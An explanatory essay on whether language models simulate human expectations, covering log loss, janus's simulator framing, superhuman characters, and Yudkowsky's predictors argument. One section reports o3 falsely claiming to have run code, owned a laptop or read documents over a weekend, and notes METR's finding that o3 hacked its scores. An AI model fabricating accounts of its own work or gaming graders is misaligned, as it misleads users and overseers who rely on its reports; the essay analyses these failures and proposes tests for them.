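# Language Models as Simulators of Human Expectations

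## What a language model predicts, and what calling it a human simulator means

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and estimates what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Some people call language models human simulators, meaning that they produce what a human would expect to see next. The term describes the content of the output. It doesn't specify how capable the program is or imply that it thinks at a human level.

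In a fantasy story, a farmhand asks a four-hundred-year-old archmage who can read minds why the river has stopped flowing. The text breaks off just before the archmage replies. Readers will expect him to know the cause, and they will expect it to be something the plot can use, such as a theft or a broken oath. A language model given the same page might continue with "A thief has your river, and you already suspect your brother." This is roughly what readers expected, including the mind-reading, although neither they nor the model can read minds.

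### Prediction, log loss and sampling

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}). The model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it.

Suppose the archmage's reply begins "The thief is a", and in a large collection of similar stories the next word is "dragon" six times in ten, "witch" three times and "banker" once. A model that has learned this pattern gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Log loss measures how well the model predicted a particular story. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so lower is better. The loss is 0.51 if that word was "dragon" and 2.30 if it was "banker". Over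 ten stories in which the words occur in these proportions, the average loss is about 0.90.

A more confident model might give "dragon" 0.9 and the other two words 0.05 each. Its loss is lower on the dragon stories (0.11) but much higher on the rest (3.00), and averages about 1.26. No set of probabilities gives a lower average loss here than 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Log loss therefore favours a model that matches the frequencies in the text over one that is overconfident about the most common word.

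To train a model, developers run it over a huge body of mostly human writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the average loss. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) puts the scale at billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. Every position in the text is a training example. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a researcher who writes as janus, draws four examples from the sentence "The answer is a question": predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on to the end.

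Repeated sampling turns these predictions into writing. The program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the example, six runs in ten would produce a dragon, and an occasional run would produce a banker. The model would then continue the story from whichever word was drawn.

### Base models and assistants

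A model that has had only this training is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt was the beginning of a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the completed passage, David, who has been after the same job for months, gives her a lukewarm reference. A base model continues a question as it would any other text. The continuation may be an answer, or it may be four more questions if the page looks like an exam paper.

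Developers can get a rough assistant out of a base model by conditioning, which means choosing input text that makes the continuation they want likely. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 set-up that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Commercial assistants also rely on post-training, in which developers adjust the model using example answers, human ratings or automatic checks until its replies are closer to what they want. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many the model could already depict, but they are unsure how complete this account is.

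The distinction matters when reading the older literature. janus wrote in 2022, before ChatGPT, and mostly about GPT-3. Shanahan and colleagues restricted their discussion to base models. Claims from either source may well hold for a post-trained assistant, but showing that they do requires a separate argument.

### The simulator and the characters

The central idea of *Simulators* (September 2022) is that the model is distinct from whatever appears in its text. The model is the simulator, a rule that takes the text so far and extends it by one step. The archmage and the farmhand are simulated characters. janus calls them "simulacra", a term that also covers things that aren't characters, such as the river.

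janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern the motion of rocks and of people with plans in the same way but have no plans themselves. Another comparison is with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, move across the grid in a direction, though the rule itself has no direction. Likewise, the archmage may want to save the valley, but the model that produces him will continue the story to his death if the text so far makes that the likely ending.

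janus argues that people are wrong to blame a model's ignorance for a wrong answer to one prompt, when another prompt might have set up a character who answers correctly. janus compares this to concluding from a student's failed exam that the laws of physics don't know the course material, even though another student passed under the same laws. janus admits that the analogy is imperfect. A trained model stores a vast amount of knowledge, and some wrong answers presumably do come from gaps in it.

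janus argues that describing the model as an agent whose only goal is to predict text, or to play parts well, leads to the wrong expectations. An agent that wanted accurate predictions would steer towards text that is easy to predict, for instance by having the archmage recite the alphabet. Next-token training doesn't encourage this. It only scores the model's predictions of text that already exists, so no prediction can make a later one easier. This argument seems right for base models. It is weaker for post-trained ones, because training on human ratings or automatic checks does score text that the model generated.

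Shanahan and colleagues reach a similar view by describing a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. On their account, the chatbot plays whatever character the opening text describes, and people can use ordinary words such as "believes" about the character without applying them literally to the program. They compare the chatbot to an improvising actor rather than one with a script, because the model doesn't settle on one fully specified character in advance.

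They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some questions, gives up and requests the answer, then has the chatbot generate that answer again. Sometimes the new answer is a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. This couldn't happen if the chatbot had picked an object at the start. They concede that a chatbot with a hidden monologue could record its choice there, so the example applies to the plain sampling loop but not to every product built on it.

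### What came next, what a reader expects, and what is true

With these terms in place, a human simulator is a system whose output is what a human would expect to see, or would believe, given the same evidence. People often confuse this with two other things a system might produce, because in everyday text all of them tend to coincide. A line of a pupil's homework, "347 × 28 =", pulls them apart:

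- The text that really came next is whatever the pupil wrote. Suppose the pupil slipped and wrote 9,616.
- The text a human reader would expect depends on the reader. Someone who skims the page expects a number somewhere near ten thousand. Someone who stops to do the sum expects 9,716.
- The truth is 9,716, whatever anybody wrote or expected.

Log loss on this page depends only on the probability the model gave to 9,616. Over many such pages, a model scores best if it gives each answer a probability equal to the share of real pupils who write it, which hardly any reader could do. The right answer is presumably the most common, followed by the usual mistakes. Truth affects the score only to the extent that people write true things.

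janus makes the last point by saying that training optimizes a model to be realistic, and that being realistic includes reproducing people's mistakes. Shanahan and colleagues have a simple case of the gap between text and truth. A model whose training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may well name France as the current champions, even while it plays a knowledgeable assistant. That is what such an assistant would have said in 2018.

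The simulator that janus describes is trained to predict the real continuation of a text. The claim that a language model gives what a human would expect is narrower. It holds where the real continuation is close to what a reader would have guessed, or where the model has learned only patterns that a reader would notice. Training guarantees neither. The claim is probably a fair approximation for the archmage's reply, since authors write for readers and share most of their expectations. It's a poorer one for the year in a timestamp, the next move in the record of a chess game or the next row in a table of measurements, where a reader's expectation may be vague and a model gets a lower loss if it finds a regularity the reader would have missed.

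The definition also leaves open which human it refers to. A child and an editor of fantasy novels would expect different replies from the archmage. Anyone checking whether a system is a human simulator must first specify which person they mean and what that person has seen.

### Two uses of the phrase

The phrase "human simulator" has a technical use that is more specific than a language model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers an AI system that guards a diamond and a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions about what the model knows. The report calls the reporter a human simulator if it answers with what a human would believe after watching the same camera footage, even when the footage is misleading. Christiano's earlier *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*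 draws much the same contrast between functions named HumanAnswer and IntendedAnswer.

The other use of "human simulator" is for language models in general, and it is unclear who started it. janus uses only "simulator". *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses an imagined conversation to apply the idea of reporting human beliefs to language models. The model in it bases each reply on what the questioner is most likely to believe. When asked whether it is now completely honest, it replies that it is. When asked for a superintelligent insight, it replies that all problems are the fault of the questioner's outgroup.

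The "expect to see" wording is just as hard to trace. Shanahan and colleagues come close when they write that the most plausible reply "conforms to the expectations we would have" of someone who fits the opening description. But they are discussing how a described character would respond, and they say the model's actual task is to match the distribution of its training text.

In both uses, the output follows what a human believes or expects instead of the facts. ARC's human watches a video and forms a belief about a diamond, while the reader of the fantasy story expects the archmage to answer the question despite knowing that he doesn't exist.

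Researchers also speak of models "simulating" people when the models stand in for study participants. *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets on matters from moral decisions to economic choices, measures how closely models reproduce people's answers. The best model in its tests scored 40.80 out of 100. Because the benchmark uses people's actual answers, a model that exactly matched a reader's guess about how strangers would answer could still score badly if that guess was wrong.

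## How a human's expectations can contain superhuman characters and powers

Readers of the archmage's story can't read minds, but they expect him to. What a human expects from a text can therefore go well beyond what a human can do. This suggests an argument that a system built only to meet human expectations would sometimes outperform humans:

1. A language model continues a text as a human would expect.
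2. In some texts, humans expect beings or powers that exceed their own.
3. So the model will depict such beings and powers.
4. Some of these depictions meet the expectation only if the output really has the superhuman quality.
5. So a sufficiently capable model will sometimes perform above human level.

The homework example showed that step 1 is only roughly true, and that it is most accurate for text written with readers in mind. Step 2 is hard to dispute, even without examples from fantasy, because people expect a pocket calculator to display the right product and a chess engine to beat them.

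Step 3 follows from the first two, but people's expectations about superhuman beings come with expectations about plots. In *Simulators*, janus points out that the ambitious villain who fails because of an oversight is a predictable pattern in stories. A model continuing a thriller about a superintelligent machine may have it leave its own power cable unguarded, a mistake such a machine would be unlikely to make. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) notes that some simulated characters also assume that their world follows clichés and typical plots.

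Step 5 depends on the words "sufficiently capable". The earlier steps show that a superhuman output would sometimes be the best continuation, but not that a given model can produce it. janus makes this reservation in the prediction orthogonality thesis in *Simulators*. According to the thesis, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". For example, a strong model can depict a hopeless chess player, but a weak model can depict a brilliant one only by leaving out the moves.

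That leaves step 4, which is true of some depictions and false of others.

### Four ways to put a superhuman ability on the page

An author can give a character a power just by writing that the character uses it. "The archmage spoke a word and stood on the far bank" is enough for the reader to accept that the archmage teleported, because the author decides what happens in the story. A model that writes this sentence has done nothing unusual. *How can LLMs be understood as “simulators”?*, a short explainer, describes a related case in which some models answer yes when a user asks whether someone forged a magic ring in Mount Doom. According to the explainer, the models have the information that the ring is fictional, but the texts in which it appears mostly treat the forging as a fact.

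An author can also describe an ability without showing it, as in "She read the conjecture twice and solved it at once." The reader accepts that she solved it without seeing the proof. Novelists often write about people cleverer than themselves in this way. A model could do the same to portray a convincing superintelligence for hundreds of pages without producing one idea that a human couldn't have had.

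The reader can check a character's work, however, when it is on the page. Suppose a character glances at a hard sudoku and fills in the grid, and the author prints the grid. A reader can confirm in a couple of minutes that no digit repeats in any row, column or box, even if solving the puzzle would have taken an hour. An incorrect grid would fail this check, so step 4 holds, but only for what the reader can see. The author may have spent all evening on the puzzle and merely described the character as solving it at a glance.

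People can solve sudokus, but the same reasoning applies to results that people could check and have so far failed to find, such as a short proof of an open problem, written in steps a mathematician can follow. A reader who checks the steps will accept only a valid proof, so meeting a human's expectations here requires a superhuman output.

Sometimes a story includes a superhuman character's work itself, but the reader can't check it. Suppose an alien engineer hands over forty pages of equations for a faster-than-light drive. The reader expects the equations to look difficult and use symbols consistently, and well-made nonsense would meet those expectations just as well as a working design.

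Readers differ in what they can check. A physicist might find the mistake on the second page of the alien's equations. Anyone who claims that a model must be superhuman to satisfy a reader should therefore specify who the reader is and how carefully they will check.

Training compares the model's predictions with existing text, and some of that text came from machines that got the answer right. Step 4 can therefore hold even for work that a reader couldn't check, which would not be the case if only human expectations mattered in training.

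### A calculator in a log file and in a novel

Most people who see "4,729 × 6,183 =" on a calculator's display don't know the answer, but they can work out parts of it. The factors are near 4,700 and 6,200, so the product is around 29 million and has eight digits. The factors end in 9 and 3, which multiply to 27, so the product ends in 7.

The right answer, 29,239,407, is one of nine million eight-digit numbers that end in 7. A careful reader could tell from the size of the factors that the product lies between 4,700 × 6,100 and 4,800 × 6,200, which leaves about 109,000 of those numbers. One factor, 6,183, is divisible by 9 because its digits add up to 18, so the product must be divisible by 9 too, which leaves about 12,000. One of these, 29,164,527, passes every test but is wrong, and the reader has to do the multiplication to rule it out.

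So a plausible answer and a correct one are different things here, and which of them training favours depends on where the text came from. In a log file from an accounting program, a working calculator produced the digits. In a spy novel, the author may have typed whatever looked right. Suppose, for simplicity, that novelists choose evenly among the nine million eight-digit numbers that end in 7. Compare a model that can multiply, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, with one that spreads its probability evenly over the nine million. Their log losses for the whole number are:

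| | Recorded from a real calculator | Invented by an author |
|---|---|---|
| Model that multiplies | 0.01 | 20.62 |
| Model that guesses plausibly | 16.01 | 16.01 |

The model that multiplies predicts recorded output far better than the guesser does. It predicts invented output somewhat worse, because it assigns a high probability to a number that the author almost certainly didn't write. Readers' expectations don't affect either result. Computing the right digits improves predictions of the log file even if no human ever looks at it.

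A model can do well on both kinds of page if it uses the surrounding text to tell them apart. In a comment under *Simulators*, Rohin Shah says a rule of thumb for base models is to work out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far, then predict what that process would write next. He says the rule isn't literally true, because some real processes do things that a model can't, but considers it a good first approximation.

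Some pages give no clue whether a number came from a real calculator or an author's imagination. Suppose nine in ten such lines come from calculators and one in ten are invented. The best available prediction then gives 29,239,407 a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among other numbers. When the program samples from this prediction, about one run in ten prints an invented number, even though the model has computed the right one. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't do the calculation.

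Often, though, the model really lacks the ability its character is supposed to have. Milička (2024) lists precise arithmetic among the tasks simulated characters struggle with, and attributes this partly to how models split text into tokens. If a model can't multiply, spreading probability evenly over the plausible answers is a sensible prediction. Sampling then picks one of them, and nothing in the text marks it as a guess. A calculator simulated this way displays a random number, which makes it a bad simulation. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, a critique of janus's essay, makes the broader point that systems can be very good at prediction yet very bad at running simulations.

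### A chess engine

A chess engine is a program that plays far better than any human. A novelist can convey this ability almost entirely through description, by saying that the machine "saw forty moves ahead" and the champion resigned. If the novel includes the moves, a club player can check that they are legal and that the final position is checkmate, but usually can't tell whether a quiet move in the middle of the game was a deep idea or a small mistake. A model that only had to satisfy this reader would need legal moves, a final checkmate and respectable play in between.

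Records of games between real engines are much harder to predict. The next move is the one the engine played, whether or not any human would have thought of it. A model gets a lower loss on these records if it can find moves of that quality, just as it gets a lower loss on the log file if it can multiply.

Even then, it wouldn't play like an engine all the time. Charlie Steiner, another commenter under *Simulators*, contrasts language models with AlphaZero, a program whose training rewarded winning. If you give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, it won't continue like him. Next-token prediction pushes a language model to continue as the player would. If the first twenty moves are full of beginners' blunders, the best prediction is more blunders. Superhuman moves should appear only when the text so far looks like the record of a superhuman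 player.

"It will play what the engine would have played" describes the task but doesn't show that the model can do it. Oliver Habryka, who thinks the core thesis of *Simulators* is wrong, makes this complaint about Shah's rule of thumb. He compares it to predicting that AlphaZero will choose whichever move most improves its chance of winning, which is true but doesn't help someone who can't find that move.

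A live game removes most of the author's freedom. Suppose a user types in moves and a model writes the replies of a fictional engine called Deep Thunder. The model can still describe Deep Thunder as brilliant, but the user has a board and can see whether the engine has just lost its queen. Even a reader who couldn't judge any of the moves in the novel can judge the engine's strength quite well by playing against it and seeing who wins.

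### A cure for Alzheimer's disease

Plenty of text comes from working calculators and real engines, but nobody has ever written down a working cure for Alzheimer's disease. A comment under *Simulators* quotes an earlier remark by Steiner that if someone trained GPT-3 on medical textbooks and prompted it for a cure, "it will tell you what humans have said about curing Alzheimer's". The result would be a plausible story with no cure in it. Steiner thought the model lacked search, a process that goes through possible treatments and finds one that works.

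The way a base model treats evidence makes the problem worse. Suppose the model is given a page with the headline "Alzheimer's cure wins Nobel Prize" and the date 2041. Every page of this kind in its training text was fiction, speculation or fraud, so the most likely explanation for the new page is that someone made it up. The best continuation is then the sort of cure that a novelist or an optimistic journalist would invent, with a named compound, a moving first patient and a modest professor. The model might continue the page this way even if it had learned enough biology to work out a real treatment. Similarly, if a page reports the result of an experiment too expensive for anyone to have run, the model may well predict what a person would have written instead of what the experiment would have shown.

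Readers wouldn't be able to tell a real cure from a false one that fits everything known so far. A neurologist could reject a cure that contradicted known biology, but the false one would go undetected until somebody tested it on patients. A language model could therefore match both human expectations and its training text without producing a real cure.

janus replied that a model might get there anyway, for two reasons. Language models probably do some search internally already, and may do more of it as they grow. A model trained on enough medical and other writing might also form better concepts than human researchers have, so that a cure is a short step for the model when it would take people many steps of reasoning and laboratory work. janus suspects that people have overlooked a good many discoveries that their existing knowledge implies, but doesn't claim to know whether a cure for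 Alzheimer's is one of them, and concedes that getting such knowledge out of the model is a further problem.

Steiner answered that the knowledge belongs to the simulated characters, and somebody has to specify a character who has it. A finished research paper may be a poor way to specify one. In *Simulators*, janus considers a prompt that asks for a solution to AI safety in the form of an article from 2,000 years in the future, and objects that the order in which an article presents a solution is probably a bad order in which to find one. A medical paper has the same drawback because it names the successful compound in its opening summary, so a model writing from top to bottom has to commit to a compound first and then defend it.

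A text in which a researcher proposes ideas, tests them and rejects most of them would leave more room for the search that Steiner found missing. Steiner later admitted that he had thoroughly underestimated how useful simulated human reasoning would be, and agreed that the same training procedure could lead to very general problem-solving. He considered it safe to simulate someone who writes a diary, because the result behaves like a person with a diary. But he warned that anything that quickly finds a cure for Alzheimer's must be doing some reasoning that isn't human, and that people can't assume it will be safe merely because it talks like a doctor.

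### Powers the character has and the system lacks

An affordance is something an agent can do in its situation, such as open a file or walk to a window. A language model on its own can only add text. The characters it depicts have all the affordances their stories give them, and this is harmless as long as the story also determines what is true.

The archmage can read the farmhand's mind because the same model writes both characters. When the archmage says "you already suspect your brother", the model can make that true in the farmhand's next line. If a real person is typing the farmhand's part, the archmage is guessing. He may guess well, since people who ask a wizard about a missing river tend to suspect someone already, but the model can't make the guess true because it doesn't write the farmhand's reply.

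Ordinary human abilities cause the same trouble and are harder to notice. Milička observes that a simulated human, or a human-like assistant, assumes it has a long-term memory. A person in its position would have one, but the system often doesn't. The character might therefore say "As we discussed last week" to a user even when this is false, because the line is natural for the character.

A model can also depict someone who has read a document that isn't there. Suppose a user pastes in the title of a blog post about language models, forgets to paste the post itself, and asks what it says about the history of the field. The model may reply that the post describes rapid progress over recent decades. This probably happens in part because the training text contains many pages that lost images or passages when the data was processed. The people who wrote those pages had seen the missing material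 and discussed it, so a model often predicts well by writing as if it had seen it too. The fault may be fairly easy to correct. Copying a quotation from the input involves quite different internal processes from making one up, so further training could plausibly teach the model to tell the two apart.

Invented search results and false claims to have run code follow the same pattern. A human expert asked for a large prime number might well say "I ran a quick script to check", and a reader would expect her to. When a model that can't run scripts writes the same thing, it meets that expectation but misleads the user.

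### Fabricated tool use in o3

Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reports that in 2025 the research lab Transluce found that o3, a post-trained OpenAI model, hallucinated actions it had supposedly taken while trying to solve tasks. In one of Transluce's examples, o3 claimed to have a laptop. Separately, a user reported that o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents that it had read in 36 seconds.

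Some commentators think o3 is behaving like a base model here, improvising a human character from very little information. They point out that the claim about the weekend is obviously false and gains the model nothing, since the user would have preferred 36 seconds. But a person given the same documents could have made the claim honestly, so it is what one would expect from a system that produces what a human would say next.

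Other explanations attribute the behavior to post-training. Interconnects suggests that OpenAI's training may have rewarded successful tool calls (requests to outside software such as a search engine or code interpreter), and that some fake calls may also have earned the reward. Such training would sometimes reinforce writing about using a tool as much as actually using one.

Training with tools may also contribute to o3's false claims that it ran code. *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained o3 to reason about when and how to use tools, and lists web search, file search and Python among those available inside ChatGPT. With those tools, "I ran the code" is often a true report. If a developer connects the same model to a program with no code interpreter, the model may be just as likely to produce that sentence, but the event it reports would be invented, like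 one in a novel rather than one in a log file.

A less charitable explanation is that o3 learned to write answers that its graders would score highly. Developers sometimes have another model grade answers against a list of criteria. If that grader can't verify whether o3 did any work, an answer may score higher for mentioning careful checking, and training will then produce more such answers. People who favour this view also cite the evaluation group METR, which found that o3 tended to "hack" its scores on other tasks.

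More than one of these explanations could be true, and each fits some of the evidence better than the others do. Training with tools accounts well for claims about running code. The claim about a weekend looks more like improvisation, because search engines and code interpreters don't take that long. A grader who likes signs of effort could account for both. Experimenters could test these explanations by giving the same prompts to a model before and after its training with tools and graders, with no tools available either time. If the earlier version claimed to run code just as often, improvisation would be the better explanation. If the claims became common only after the training, the rewards would be the more likely cause. Experimenters could also state in the prompt that no tools are available. A model that is merely filling in an underspecified character should then stop claiming to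 have used them.

The product's developer can check any single reply without determining the cause. The software around the model runs the tools, so it can record every call and compare the record with what the assistant claims to have done.

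## Why simulating human expectations is not the same as human-level ability

An output can be exactly what a person would have said and still be useless, as with o3's story about a weekend of reading. Something similar goes wrong when people call a language model "human-level". Human-level ability means performing a stated task about as well as a stated group of humans, and with a language model people could have any of these tasks in mind:

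- predicting text, which log loss measures
- whatever a simulated character does within the text, such as solving crimes or losing at chess
- getting something done in the world, such as writing code that runs

A model can simulate human expectations well without showing human-level ability. Suppose it reads forty pages of homework by a pupil who always forgets to carry the one. The best prediction for page forty-one contains the same mistake, so an excellent predictor will depict a character who is bad at arithmetic.

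A brilliant character may produce worthless work. In a courtroom drama, a barrister who has never lost a case can win another by citing a precedent that the author made up, but a real lawyer who filed the same argument would lose. Conversely, if a user asks for a scene in which a nervous trainee reads out the steps for resetting a router, the steps may well be correct and get the user's own router working again.

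Doing a task well doesn't require predicting text well either. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly but can't predict text at all. People write more coherent text than GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people are worse than small versions of GPT-2 at predicting the next token of a web page.

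### How able a simulated character can be

According to janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, a predictive model can give its characters any goal, and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. A model could depict a doctor or a poisoner, and make either one competent or incompetent. The thesis is named after an older one in AI safety, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In a footnote, janus adds the assumption that training produced a predictor and not a system that picked up some other aim.

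It seems that a character can be less able than the model but not more able, because the model writes everything the character says. Whether this is true depends on what counts as the model's ability.

Each token comes from one pass through the network, which does a limited amount of computation. Suppose a model can't produce the digits of 4,729 × 6,183 straight away. A character who works on paper may still get there:

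- 4,729 × 3 = 14,187
- 4,729 × 80 = 378,320
- 4,729 × 100 = 472,900
- 4,729 × 6,000 = 28,374,000
- total: 29,239,407

Each line is fairly easy, and the text stores the intermediate results so that the network doesn't have to. If "power" means what the network can do in one pass, this character has exceeded it. If it means what the model can do by writing any amount of text, the bound holds, but mostly by definition, because the character's ability can only come from the model.

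Written steps may matter during training too. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites earlier work arguing that next-token training can teach some otherwise unlearnable tasks if the training text spells out every step. But mistakes add up over long tasks. A character who gets each step right 99% of the time and never checks its work will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

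Tools raise the limit further. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes products that add the result of each tool call to the text the model sees next. A model that can't multiply even on paper could then send the problem to a calculator and copy the answer. It could also beat a grandmaster by copying moves from a chess engine.

Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict janus, because a calculator produced the digits and the model didn't simulate them. But the user still sees a character who is much better at arithmetic than the model. Anyone who uses the bound to predict what an assistant can do should account for its tools and the number of attempts it gets. If a model finds a valid proof in one run out of 200, and a program can check proofs, a thousand runs will produce at least one valid proof about 99% of the time.

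### Text that is easier to write than to predict

janus's bound leaves open what limits the model itself. Many people assume that the limit is the ability of the humans who wrote the training text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues against this. The argument of Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, goes roughly like this:

1. Training scores a language model on how much probability it gave to the token that really came next.
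2. Some text is much harder to predict than to write.
3. A model could therefore match the people who wrote its training text and still have room to improve its score.
4. So training goes on rewarding improvement past human level.
5. Predicting all this text is a different task from being a human, and a harder one, so it would be surprising if a model that did it well thought the way humans do.

One of his examples for step 2 is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Suppose a line reads "54,173,879 = 6,841 × 7,919". The writer picked two primes from a table, multiplied them and wrote the product first, which takes a minute by hand. Someone who sees only "54,173,879 =" has to factor the number, and would need almost 900 divisions to reach 6,841 by trying each prime in turn.

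Log loss reflects this difference. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 1,061 four-digit primes has a loss of 6.97 on the first factor. A model that can factor the number and gives 6,841 a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. If the primes had come before their product in the text, the model would only have had to multiply them.

A computer can instantly multiply two primes of several hundred digits, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't predict a list that gives such products before their primes, but his point is that its training would reward it for doing so. The same is true of a page that lists hashes before their plaintexts. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and its designers try to make it impossible to work out the text from the string. Anyone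 can produce such a page in seconds by starting from the plaintexts.

A human reader would accept any line of the list whose primes multiply to the right product, and someone writing the page could choose any primes they liked. But training scores the model on the particular line that somebody else wrote, so a system that met human expectations perfectly could still have a high loss on this page.

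Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. Scientists writing a results section already know what their experiment found, and journalists writing a news story already know what happened that day, but a model has to predict both. A songwriter can spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict word by word.

He also distinguishes making errors from predicting them. A typist can write "recieve" without thinking. To predict which words she will misspell, you would need to know her habits, and knowing how to spell would help. An actor could play her and reproduce her misspellings without being a bad speller.

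Steps 1 to 4 look sound, and they are enough to refute the idea that prediction stops rewarding ability at the human level. Step 5 is more doubtful, because rewarding an ability doesn't determine whether or how a model acquires it.

### Copying the steps that people take

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ARC report, replied to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023. He agreed that a language model is best thought of as a predictor and that it would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it.

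Given a news story about an election that breaks off before the result, a model could name the winner immediately, or it could first write out an analyst's reasoning about polls and turnout. If the forecasts are better with the reasoning, some of the model's ability comes from predicting what a person would say next. It has learned steps that people use, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when people use them.

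Christiano thought that answering directly would be better in some ways, since models have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. For most economically relevant work, though, he expected copying the steps people take to be more useful. A near-perfect predictor would have little use for those steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before anyone built one. It is therefore an empirical question which kind of thinking matters more in the meantime.

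If he is right, much of a model's ability comes from imitating people, and step 5 is wrong about much of what current models do. His view also fits the long multiplication above, where the model gets the product by writing what a person with a pencil would write.

Other commenters asked how much the difficulty of a task reveals about a system trained on it. One imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before you play. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a program trained on this game wins a third of the time, it has learned nothing about codebreaking, because random play wins just as often.

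Another commenter pointed out that people try to predict lottery numbers, and that we can learn very little from this about what people are like. A system with limited resources tends to use them where they reduce its errors most, so a language model would not use them to guess somebody's random slips. Systematic mistakes are worth predicting, but often the simplest way to predict them is to imitate the person by following the same faulty procedure.

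In a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a reader complained that the title overstates the argument. The examples show that the training task is prediction, but not that the trained model isn't an imitator or a simulator. The reader noted that Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to a narrower claim, that being an actual human isn't enough to solve the task GPT is trained on. This narrower claim seems right. The title's contrast is also partly a matter of wording, since janus uses "simulating" to mean repeatedly sampling from a predictor.

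### Whether models level off near human ability

The belief that Yudkowsky attacks in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is common. One commenter on the post describes skilled Google engineers who thought that even enormous networks must stop at human-level intelligence because the internet is at that level.

Nothing in a language model's architecture would make it stop improving at human-level ability. Suppose developers trained the same architecture on hourly temperature, pressure and wind readings from weather stations. Its forecasts would improve until it ran short of data, capacity or predictable patterns in the weather, regardless of how accurately a person could forecast from the same readings.

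Web pages contain temperature tables, election results and program logs, none of which depend on how clever the person who posted them was. This weakens the argument that text imposes a ceiling because it records only people, unlike weather station data, which records the atmosphere.

Lin, in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples people draw from it. Lin says that a cruder version of the claim, that a model produces the average of what it has read, confuses the two. The model that continued the archmage's story writes a dragon or a banker, not their average, and a different opening could make the banker the most likely continuation. Lin attributes the familiar assistant voice partly to long, cautious instructions and to sampling settings that favour likely words, which developers can change.

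janus goes further and argues that the best performer in the training data doesn't set the limit, because a model can learn from the patterns in all of the data together. The evidence in *Simulators* was weak, however. janus cited the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions in games and control tasks, as performing extremely well after training on random behaviour. One of its developers replied that with random data it reached only 4% of the performance it reached with expert data. Chess models that outplay the people in their training data are better evidence.

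A more careful version of the levelling-off claim is that progress from prediction alone could slow near human level on many tasks. Once a model has learned most of what people put into their writing, the remaining gains may be small or out of reach, like factoring huge numbers. The examples of the primes and the weather stations don't rule this out. By 2024, though, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post considered the question academic because developers had added other kinds of training, which now include training on checkable results.

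### People and models at next-token prediction

Researchers can test whether models stop at the human level in prediction itself. Shlegeris and colleagues did this with two online games. In one, 60 people worked through passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, guessing each token before seeing the correct one.

People guessed correctly 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

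Tokens are an awkward unit for people because many are fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because people had struggled with the fragments or because the filter removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

The other game estimated people's log loss, which is harder because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one from a small GPT-2 model, and rated how likely each was. Enough of these comparisons give the probability a player assigns to the real token. Suppose the real word is "hay", and a player thinks "straw" is twice as likely, "grass" and "corn" are each half as likely, and nothing else is possible. The weights relative to "hay" are 1, 2, ½ and ½, which add up to 4, so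 the player gives "hay" a probability of ¼. The researchers sampled a few alternatives for each passage and corrected for the fact that GPT-2 generates likely tokens more often.

People did worse than the small models here too, but this result is less reliable. The test covered only 120 passages, players had to choose from 11 fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing. A player with a good sense of what comes next could still lose points by being bad at stating probabilities.

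An earlier estimate put people well ahead of GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected it because it extrapolated a curve far beyond the weak models used to fit it. Their own games used models from 2019 to 2021, and later models presumably have a larger lead over people.

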